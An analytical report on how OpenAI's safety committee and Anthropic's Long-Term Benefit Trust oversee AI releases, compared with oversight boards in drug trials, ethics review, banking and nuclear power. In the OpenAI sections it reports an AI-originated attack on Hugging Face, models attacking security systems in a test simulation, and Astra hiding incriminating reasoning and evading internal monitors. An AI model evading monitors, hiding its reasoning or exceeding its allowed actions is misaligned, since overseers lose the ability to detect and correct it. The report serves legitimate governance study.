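The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board and oversees safety practices in the development and deployment of models. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The Foundation and the business also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety.

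The memorandum mentions the power to halt a release but not a power to halt training or internal use. This omission matters because the Hugging Face attack came from a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The committee might claim power over training and internal use from its authority over development, or from the words "up to and including", which suggest that it can also take lesser measures. A board resolution of 15 September 2024 defines the committee's authority and may contain the details, but Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025 that OpenAI had not published it.

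The approval right has the usual weakness of a contract in court, but the Foundation can also dismiss the business's directors, which is a stronger remedy.

### What the committee learns and who can enforce its powers

Kolter may attend every meeting of the business's board and its committees as an observer. He must receive all the information that those directors regularly get, and any additional information they get on safety and security. This prevents managers from telling the business's board about a danger while keeping it from the committee, but it doesn't help if they tell neither.

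The committee can also seek information through the Foundation. The business must give the Foundation, at no charge, the staff, models and research access it reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. A committee with its own investigators could make good use of that right. Not For Private Gain questions whether part-time directors could supervise a company of thousands without full-time staff and outside experts, and the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to hire any for them.

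The attorneys general are responsible for enforcement, because a charity has no shareholders who could sue on the public's behalf. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Bonta supervises charitable assets in California. The Foundation's directors must meet his office twice a year if he asks, and senior managers of the business every quarter. The Foundation must also tell him in advance of any material change to the committee's authority, and give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint the business's directors.

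Bonta is entitled to notice of a change but cannot veto it. If he objected, he could try to stop it in court, and the parties have agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco will hear disputes about the memorandum, which sets no fines. OpenAI does not have to tell him each time the committee approves a release or demands a change, so he might learn of a bad decision only after the harm. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. To prove this, they would need to know what the committee had seen and why it made its decision, so the coalition wants them to require each important decision to be recorded in writing when it is made.

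### The same people on both boards

The Foundation's power over the business is a weaker check if the same people run both. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website that graded the company on the first anniversary of the agreement, counts 11 Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the business's board. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Official documents support both exceptions. The memorandum bars the committee's chair from the business's board, and the Foundation's announcement gives Christiano only a non-voting observer's seat there.

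If the Foundation voted on whether to remove the business's directors for putting revenue before safety, nine of the 11 people voting would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves or their closest colleagues. The memorandum addresses this with annual training on the different duties of each seat, given partly by the business's own chief compliance officer. Training may help directors who are confused about which duty applies, but it will do little for those who are reluctant to admit a mistake.

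Delaware's terms required that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the business's board. Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies that. The California memorandum is less clear. It calls for "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, besides the chair. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed, so his appointment wouldn't count if "current" refers to that date. It seems more natural, though, to read "current" as referring to the end of the one-year period. The website, which tends to be critical of OpenAI, says the company met the requirement.

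Elsewhere, the website claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the safety committee properly, but no clause does so. Instead, the business must provide resources when the Foundation asks for them. In May 2025, answering an earlier petition from critics of the restructuring, OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". Even if OpenAI complied fully with this memorandum, a large majority of the directors would still sit on both boards.

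The Foundation also has a financial reason to avoid delays. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, so a halt that lowered the company's value by 1% would have cost it $1.3 billion. It will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would take growth of roughly 17% a year. Not For Private Gain warns that this reward could bias the committee towards speed. Some directors may also have personal interests. The report card, citing evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, lists D'Angelo among the directors and executives with shares in Cerebras. Cerebras, a supplier, signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. D'Angelo was on the safety committee when it gained its new powers in 2024.

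### Who decided to pause training and release Astra?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training, delayed its most capable model and then released it. All three decisions concerned model development or release, which the committee oversees.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped certain training for two weeks, including some for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra for longer. The biggest restarted on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

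Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company had also slowed Astra's release to add safety tests. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began the release on 3 September but limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

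The evidence for releasing Astra was mixed. It refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra is harder to monitor. It has more control over its written reasoning, is less likely to put incriminating information there, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to. Those monitors are one of the main safeguards on the model, so someone had to judge whether Astra's better behaviour made up for the weaker monitoring.

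OpenAI doesn't identify that person or body in either post, writing "we" throughout and mentioning no board, committee or named executive. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses for severe risks, describes how such decisions are generally made. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, assesses the risk, and the company's leaders then decide under the committee's oversight. TechCrunch, in a report that InternetUA carried in Ukrainian, says the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra. Both descriptions can be accurate, since managers may make the first decision and the committee may overrule it.

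OpenAI's published accounts of the pauses and the release therefore do not show whether the committee ordered the company's decisions, approved them or only heard about them. The rules suggest that managers made the first decision on the release. When TechCrunch reported in September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach. The committee may have acted in private, for instance by demanding the extra tests that delayed Astra.

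Even a record of the committee approving the pauses would prove little about its strength, because managers had their own reasons to stop after the attack. Better evidence would be a case in which managers wanted to release a model, the committee refused, and the model stayed unreleased. OpenAI could disclose such a case months later without revealing technical secrets. The test that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would also require OpenAI to name the person responsible for the decision to release Astra.

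### A critic joins the committee

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee on 9 September, six days after Astra's release began. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. He is better equipped than most directors to tell whether a safety test measures what it should.

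In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, though he stresses that these are subjective estimates. He expects that AI systems may soon automate AI research, which could make AI advance faster than developers learn to control it. He also fears that training agents to maximise rewards may teach them to undermine human control and hide what they have done. He thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and he says his decision is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices.

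Christiano kept his job as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself from all model evaluations at the center and from everything there related to OpenAI. The recusal avoids the most obvious conflict, in which he would test a model for the government and then vote on its release. It also means the government can't use one of its experts to evaluate models. Some overlap remains, because his advice on general standards could affect OpenAI and its competitors even when he names none of them.

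As one new member, Christiano cannot outvote the rest of the committee, and he is only a non-voting observer on the business's board. But he can ask better questions, and his resignation would attract a good deal of attention. He wants the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot yet judge his committee that way, because OpenAI has not published the committee's decisions on Astra.

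The committee's success will also depend on employees being willing to report bad news. In October 2026 OpenAI defended firing safety researchers over an alleged breach of trust, while the researchers said the firings would make others afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Whether or not the firings were justified, frightened employees are unlikely to volunteer warnings. Kolter and Christiano could use the Foundation's right of access to staff to interview safety researchers without their managers present.

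## The power to choose directors: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and is one of OpenAI's main competitors, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects four of the company's seven directors. Those four can outvote the other three if they vote together. The trust cannot halt a release, as OpenAI's safety committee can. Paul Christiano, who joined that committee in September 2026, was a trustee at Anthropic until April 2024.

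Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors decide how to weigh this purpose against the interests of shareholders and of the people the company affects, so it matters who they are. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as Anthropic's main addition to the public benefit corporation form. Through the trust, people with no financial interest in the company choose most of the directors.

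### Who votes on what

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a description of its business and governance. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October and was amended on 2 November. Anthropic set the price at $83 a share on 18 November and trading began the next day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion.

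Anthropic now has five classes of shares, and the public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share; 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three directors | No |
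| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The single Class F share keeps its 50.1% even if Anthropic issues more ordinary shares. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the share, and the majority decides. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders control the outcome and public shareholders can't outvote them. The seven also own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, roughly 13% of those outstanding.

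*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the arrangement with those of other companies whose founders keep control. The trust is the main difference. Anthropic's founders can fill three board seats but, on paper, not the other four.

### From the trustees to a decision

The trust is supposed to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). Under the published rules, neither managers nor outsiders vote on who becomes a trustee. Managers therefore can't easily punish a trustee for an unwelcome decision, but outsiders also can't replace trustees who do too little. The trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published when loops wrote on 7 October, may contain further rules.

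Trustees have sometimes left faster than the trust replaced them. Jason Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with the work of RAND, a research organisation. Christiano left four months later for a job at a US government institute. According to an update to the critical essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, this left three trustees, who were to choose replacements "in due course".

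The trust's Class T share gives it no general vote on the company's affairs. Trustees who thought a model was dangerous couldn't order Anthropic to stop training it or to withhold it from customers. They also couldn't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. They would have to persuade the directors they had elected or replace them. A majority of the board could then use its ordinary powers to delay the model, demand more tests or dismiss the chief executive.

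A director chosen by the trust does not have to vote as the trustees wish. She has to balance the same three interests as every other director, even on questions of safety. She could properly vote against a delay if she believed it would cost shareholders a great deal and protect the public very little. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, may consider only the mission on safety questions.

The trustees also need to hear about a danger in time to act. The company's charter, as it stood in early October, required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. According to loops, this is presumably meant to let the trust intervene through its directors. The requirement would help if Anthropic planned to hand over its best model, but if a test went wrong inside the company, as one did at OpenAI in June, the trustees would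 probably depend on directors or employees to tell them.

The board has a safety and risk committee, which could be a source of such news. Its two members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. loops counts both among the trust's directors, though in Liddell's case this is an inference. No Anthropic manager sits on the committee, which makes it easier for members to question management. But Narasimhan has another large company to run, and the two would need two more votes to win on a divided board.

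### Two votes on a seven-member board

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model next week and some directors propose delaying it three months for further tests. The three directors the founders can elect oppose the delay, and three of the trust's directors support it. The trust's fourth director has the deciding vote.

If the seventh director sides with the trust's other three directors, the delay passes 4–3, and Amodei would have to obey or risk dismissal by the same majority. If the seventh director sides with the founders' three, the proposal is defeated 4–3 and the release goes ahead. The trust could then remove the seventh director and elect someone else, but customers might be using the model before the new board met.

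If the other three directors are united against the trustees' position, a single dissent among the trust's four directors is enough to defeat it. If each of the four had a 90% chance of supporting a delay that the trustees wanted, and they decided independently, all four would support it only 66% of the time. The directors would talk to one another, and one of the founders' choices might be persuaded too. Still, choosing four directors gives the trust much less power than it would have if it controlled the board's decisions directly.

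An empty seat weakens the trust's influence further. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's seats, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors in the trust's seats and three in the others. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei could have decided a 3–3 vote about a release. Anthropic describes the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" board, which counts all seats, including empty ones. The trustees could have restored their majority among sitting directors by filling the seat.

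Who can block a candidate for the seventh seat also matters. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, exempts a "controlled company" from some of its rules, including the one requiring an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that the trust's power over the board gives Anthropic this status, and the company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She is the chief executive's sister and chairs the board. The independent trust's power has therefore allowed a senior manager to help choose candidates for the board.

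This matters little for the three seats that the founders' votes would fill anyway, but it would matter much more if the committee had a say over one of the trust's four seats. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls one of those four seats "trickier" than the others. If the trust needed the committee's consent to fill that seat, for example, it could choose only three directors freely, and managers could influence the choice of the person with the deciding vote.

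### Who can overrule or end the trust

Critics have worried for years that someone could overrule the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the registration statement, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. loops found no way for stockholders to do this in the charter as it stood in October 2026. Under that charter, converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent as well as large majorities of several other classes. But loops presumed that the unpublished trust agreement let a large majority of stockholders dissolve the trust.

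After reading the registration statement, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote through their Class E shares, and their voting power depends almost entirely on how many ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. If he is right, the trust is well protected from outside investors but much less protected from the founders and employees it oversees.

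OpenAI's experience in November 2023 suggests that employees may side with a chief executive they admire. Anthropic's rule at least gives more votes to people who have promised to give their shares away and so have less to gain personally from a higher share price. They may still want the price to rise so that their charities receive more.

The founders' special vote can also end. If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. At least five of the seven founders would have to leave first, and the process would then take about 18 months. Until then, each departure concentrates power among the rest. With three founders left, two of them could direct 50.1%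 of the vote.

Once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic will divide its board into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. The company has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share passes to someone who doesn't have to serve its mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. This would preserve their duty to balance interests, but the new holder could choose who serves as a director.

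### The pause pledge of February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its safety policy's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The trust exists to keep commercial interests from outweighing the public's, so it had reason to act when Anthropic weakened a safety promise because of competition.

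The public record doesn't show what the trust did. The trustees may have approved the change, objected to it or learned of it too late to matter. They may also have lacked the votes to prevent it. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company planned in 2023 to phase in the trust's seats and promised it a majority of the board within four years, so the deadline was more than a year away. Kreps resigned in May, and loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest, so his departure doesn't look like a protest or a punishment.

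This silence doesn't prove that the trust failed. A trustee who cared only about safety could have supported the change because, if Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. The company makes a similar argument in its registration statement. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. But a trust that protects the public's interest should be able to tell the public whether it agreed with such an important change, and why.

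Amodei made a broader promise when the shares began trading. He wrote that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This sounds closer to the old pledge than to the February policy because it makes no exception for competition. If he broke it, the trust's directors would be in the best position to object.

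### The case for the design, and the doubts

The trust's main advantage is that its members don't get richer when Anthropic does. At the offering price, each founder's ordinary shares were worth about $20 billion, so a delay that lowered the share price by 1% would cost each founder around $200 million on paper, while a trustee would lose nothing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. This considerably reduces their personal interest, but the remaining fifth would still be worth about $4 billion to each founder.

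The design also protects directors from investors. Someone who bought every Class A share would still have less than half the general vote and no say over the trust's four seats. Investors who dislike a costly delay can sell their shares or complain, but they can't replace the board. This is an improvement on an ordinary listed company, whose shareholders can vote out directors who spend too much on safety.

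Anthropic's spending commitments add to the commercial pressure from investors. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and $69.8 billion of that is due within 12 months. The amount due is slightly more than a year's revenue at the rate of its third quarter, and it made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. Directors who delayed a major model would have to consider how the company would pay those bills. For now it could afford to wait, because it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it received the money from the offering.

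Critics can fairly object that the founders hold too much of the remaining power. They elect three directors, two of them are the chief executive and the president, and they may be able to overrule the trust with the employees' help. Anthropic answers in its filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Control by seven people is also safer than control by one, since four of them would have to agree. But these seven have worked together for years and left OpenAI as a group, so they seem less likely than seven strangers to vote against one another.

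The trust acts indirectly, through its power over who sits on the board, and this is a more serious weakness in an emergency. On slow questions such as research priorities or the general safety policy, directors could plausibly listen to the trustees simply because they know the trustees can replace them. That is much less likely to be enough when someone has to stop a dangerous test within hours. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and trustees without technical knowledge might not recognise the emergency.

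There is no published case of the trust using its powers against Anthropic's management. This may be because managers changed their plans after the trustees objected privately, or because the trustees never objected to anything important. Publishing the trust agreement and the related voting agreement, as loops urges, would show who can overrule whom. But the trust would also have to disclose some of its advice to the board before outsiders could see how the trustees behave when they and the founders disagree.

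## How oversight boards have performed in other sectors

Boards in medicine, banking, nuclear power and social media have longer public records than OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust. Many of these records show that a board acted, for example by rejecting a study or restoring a deleted post. Proving that a board reduced harm is much harder, because it requires a good estimate of what would have happened without the board.

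### Clinical trials and stopping rules

In many large drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo, so they can't see a pattern of harm as it develops. The trial's data and safety monitoring board, made up of outside experts, can see one because it reviews both groups' results while the trial is running. It then advises the sponsor whether to continue.

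The Women's Health Initiative, a US government research programme, tested whether hormone pills could prevent heart disease in women past menopause. In one of its trials, 8,506 women took estrogen plus progestin and 8,102 took a placebo. The plan allowed for 15 checks of the results, one every six months. Each check is another opportunity to mistake a chance difference for a real effect. If a board reacted the first time a difference passed the usual 5% test of statistical significance, about a fifth of trials of a drug with no effect would produce a false alarm over 15 checks.

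The usual remedy is a stopping rule. Before the results come in, the board and the statisticians write down how large a difference must be at each check for the board to consider stopping. They set a very high threshold for the early checks, when a handful of cases can produce a large difference, and lower it as the data accumulate.

*Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the trial's statisticians drew up the rule for stopping it early. They invented several sets of results and asked each board member whether they would stop, continue or be undecided. This let members find out where they disagreed before they faced a real decision. Under the final rule, stopping for harm required one disease, such as breast cancer, to cross its own limit and a combined index of serious illnesses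 and deaths to indicate harm overall. The rule required less evidence for harm than for benefit because the volunteers were healthy.

The breast cancer results crossed their limit in an April 2002 analysis. By then 160 women on hormones had developed invasive breast cancer, compared with 116 on the placebo. The test score, which moves further from zero as a difference becomes harder to explain by chance, was −3.19, and the limit was −2.32. The combined index also indicated harm. The next board meeting was about eight weeks away, so the staff repeated the analysis with two more months of data. The new score, −2.92, was still past the limit. On 31 May the board unanimously recommended stopping, and the director of the sponsoring institute, who attended the meeting, agreed.

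The board had been slower to act on other warnings. The trial's planners assumed that hormones take years to have their full effect, so their statistics gave little weight to early differences. But heart disease, strokes and blood clots rose early. The board also asked for unweighted figures, and in 2000 and 2001 it had the investigators warn the participants. It let the trial continue because the balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain, according to *Early end for HRT clinical trial* (2002) from Fred Hutch, the cancer centre that coordinated the research.

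In a parallel trial of estrogen alone, no disease had crossed its limit by November 2003, but stroke was close, and the board members could not agree on what to do. The institute convened a separate committee and ended the trial in February 2004. In both trials, the board could only make recommendations, and the sponsor had the power to stop the trial.

The placebo group makes it possible to estimate how much harm the 2002 decision prevented. HealthDay's *Hormone Therapy Trial Halted* reports that over a year, 10,000 women on the combined pills might have eight more invasive breast cancers and eight more strokes than a similar group not taking them, but six fewer colorectal cancers. Across all events in the combined index, the data from Anderson and colleagues imply that about 19 more women per 10,000 had a serious event each year. If that gap had lasted for the trial's remaining three years,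 stopping it spared roughly 50 participants a serious event. This estimate is rough, and one famous success is weak evidence about monitoring boards in general. Others may have missed dangers or stopped useful trials too soon.

An AI developer's board could copy the method by working through hypothetical results before a model is tested and agreeing which ones would halt the work, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed test environment. The on-call staff at OpenAI who let the evaluation continue in June 2026 would then have had an instruction to follow and would not have had to decide for themselves.

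AI developers would find the trial's statistics harder to copy. A trial has a placebo group, and its harms are common enough to count. An AI developer can count escapes and near misses, but it can't wait for a series of catastrophes, and it may choose the wrong measure, as the planners of the hormone trial did with heart disease. It also has less time to act. At the trial's average rate, the pills would have caused about one extra breast cancer among the participants in the eight weeks before the board met, whereas the attack on Hugging Face was over in three days.

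### Research ethics boards and a fictitious study

Unlike trial monitors, research ethics boards, which Americans call institutional review boards, decide whether a study can begin. Federal rules require their approval for most research on human subjects, and they can demand changes or refuse. Congress began requiring these boards in 1974, after the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Most boards belong to universities, but independent ones review studies for a fee.

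In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, told a House subcommittee about its undercover test of the boards that review research on human subjects. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO investigators invented a company, a researcher with forged credentials and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the Food and Drug Administration's examples of products that pose a significant risk. The investigators sent their plan to three independent boards, which they chose because the initial paperwork was light.

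One board approved the study unanimously after minor edits, and its minutes describe the plan as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared the device. Nobody on the board checked the claim, though a search of the agency's online database would have found no clearance. A member of another board called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". That board and a third asked for documents that didn't exist, including the results of animal tests, and the investigators gave up.

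The investigators also created a fake ethics board and advertised it with the words "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial that involved invasive surgery.

This test proves that a board could approve a dangerous study on the basis of false documents. It can't show how often that happens, because the investigators tested only three boards and chose them because they required little paperwork. Two of the three noticed the danger, which is evidence in the boards' favour.

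GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) examined a system of about 2,300 boards. The Food and Drug Administration averaged 133 inspections a year, and the other responsible office aimed for three or four routine ones. At that rate, inspectors would need about 17 years to visit every board once. Independent boards reviewed 48% of research on experimental drugs in 2021, up from 25% in 2012, and some policymakers worried that these boards might put revenue ahead of protecting participants. Neither agency had assessed how well the boards protect people, partly because nobody had a validated way to measure it. After almost half a century of compulsory review, there was no good estimate of how many injuries the boards had prevented.

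For AI, the 2009 test is mainly a warning about letting developers choose and pay their own outside reviewers. A developer in a hurry would be tempted to pick the reviewer that required the least paperwork. A regulator or internal auditor could easily reuse the undercover method by sending an AI oversight board a fictitious safety report containing a false claim to see whether anyone checked it. But members of an ethics board can learn from reviewing many similar studies, whereas an AI board may face only a few major decisions a year, each about a system unlike the last.

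### Bank risk committees and chief risk officers

Banks provide the best statistical evidence on whether oversight inside a company changes its behaviour. A bank's risk committee is a group of directors who supervise its risk-taking, and its chief risk officer is the executive in charge of risk across the business. They can restrain traders and lenders only as far as the full board and chief executive support them.

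Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They built an index of the strength of each bank's risk management from six facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer or an equivalent;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether he or she was among the bank's five highest-paid executives;
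- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether at least one independent director on the risk committee had experience in banking or finance;
- whether the committee met more often than the average for all the banks.

The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of days in a year, which averaged 4.7%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the financial crisis had 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, and fewer bad loans. From 1995 to 2010, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with tail risk between 5.4% and 13.2% lower the following year, depending on the method. That would reduce an average loss of 4.7% on the worst days to between 4.1% and 4.4%, a useful but modest improvement.

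The association may not be causal. A cautious bank might both avoid dangerous loans and hire a powerful risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences in culture. But a bank that became more cautious after a bad year might have cut its risks and strengthened its controls at the same time, so they also predicted each bank's score from the changes that other banks of similar size had made after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The association remained. Even so, they call the two explanations "very difficult to empirically distinguish", and banks of similar size may have faced other pressures in common.

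The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a better test because it forced some banks to change. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to create these positions with banks that already had them, and banks just above the size threshold with banks just below it.

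They found no reduction in risk that they could attribute to the committees or the officers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) reports the results of a later version with data up to 2018. Across 120 variations of the analysis, the new oversight was associated with significantly lower risk in 3%, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant difference in 83%. Some banks may have appointed people merely to satisfy the law, and others may have taken more risk because they felt safer with someone watching.

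This is stronger evidence about cause than the earlier association, but it concerns only the presence of a committee or an officer, not their quality. Other parts of the same law could also have hidden a small effect, and the 2019 version did find that bank risk fell after the law passed.

The two findings are compatible because every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, at least on their broad definition, so the remaining differences were in rank, pay, expertise and activity. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues also find in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* that setting up a risk committee does not lower a bank's risk on average. They argue that a committee can still be valuable, which makes sense if its job is to keep a bank at the level of risk it has chosen.

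A law that only required every AI developer to have a safety committee might therefore achieve very little. Lawmakers would probably do better to ask what the members know, how often they meet and how senior a person reports to them. But the bank studies mostly measure danger by movements in share prices, which reflect losses to shareholders, and an AI developer could be a safe investment while still endangering other people.

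### Peer inspection in nuclear power

A partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 led American nuclear companies to inspect one another. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year on the recommendation of a panel set up by President Jimmy Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

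INPO's inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants. They examine how people run a reactor as well as whether the equipment works, and INPO briefs the plant's chief executive on what they find. CSIS, a Washington research institute, has published slides that describe the inspections as "intrusive". GAO noted that INPO's standards are broader and more demanding than the legal minimum. INPO also studies accidents and near misses at each plant and shares the lessons with the others.

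INPO has no legal authority over the companies, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) points out. Only the operator or the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a reactor. INPO relies on embarrassment among chief executives and on an industry insurer that takes its ratings into account.

Plants have improved greatly since INPO began. American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 and about 90% from the early 2000s. Output is only an indirect sign of safety, though a plant that rarely breaks down puts less strain on its emergency systems. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's trade association, credits INPO along with the operators' own safety culture, a strong regulator and the regulator's greater focus on the most serious risks. Experience and better equipment probably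 helped too. Because all the operators joined INPO, there are no similar American plants without peer inspection for comparison, and nobody can say with much confidence how much of the improvement INPO caused.

In February 2002, a very large hole was found in the reactor vessel's lid at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. Acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through the steel over several years, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither peer nor federal inspectors had caught the corrosion in time. At a later U.S. House hearing, a member cited the hole as one of a few very serious incidents that had raised doubts about the regulator's ability to find problems. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report on the case, criticised the regulator for misjudging the plant's safety and for how it decided to let the operator delay a shutdown.

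This miss shows that two layers of inspection can fail together, though peer inspectors may have prevented other accidents that nobody heard about. The two sets of inspectors can also disagree. In 1993 the advocacy group Public Citizen compared INPO's assessments of 56 facilities with the regulator's and reported numerous disparities (Selin, *Review of NRC Activities in Response to Public Citizen's Comparison*). The public could rarely make such comparisons, because INPO keeps its reports confidential. Its report on Davis-Besse became public through a leak (Ideastream Public Media, 2002). Confidentiality may make plant staff more candid, but it prevents outsiders from judging the inspectors.

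AI developers could inspect one another in a similar way. A rival's engineers would probably recognise a badly contained test sooner than most outside directors would, but they would also see trade secrets. Nuclear companies often served different regions and had little to gain from another company's accident, which could turn the public against all of them. An AI developer might win customers after a rival's accident, though it too would risk tighter regulation. Inspections every year or two suit nuclear plants, which change slowly, but would be too infrequent for AI models.

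INPO also worked alongside a regulator that could close a nuclear plant. In 2010 a White House commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar body for oil companies, and its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said such a body would have to supplement strong federal regulation. Peer inspectors at AI companies would currently have no comparable regulator to back them up.

### Meta's Oversight Board

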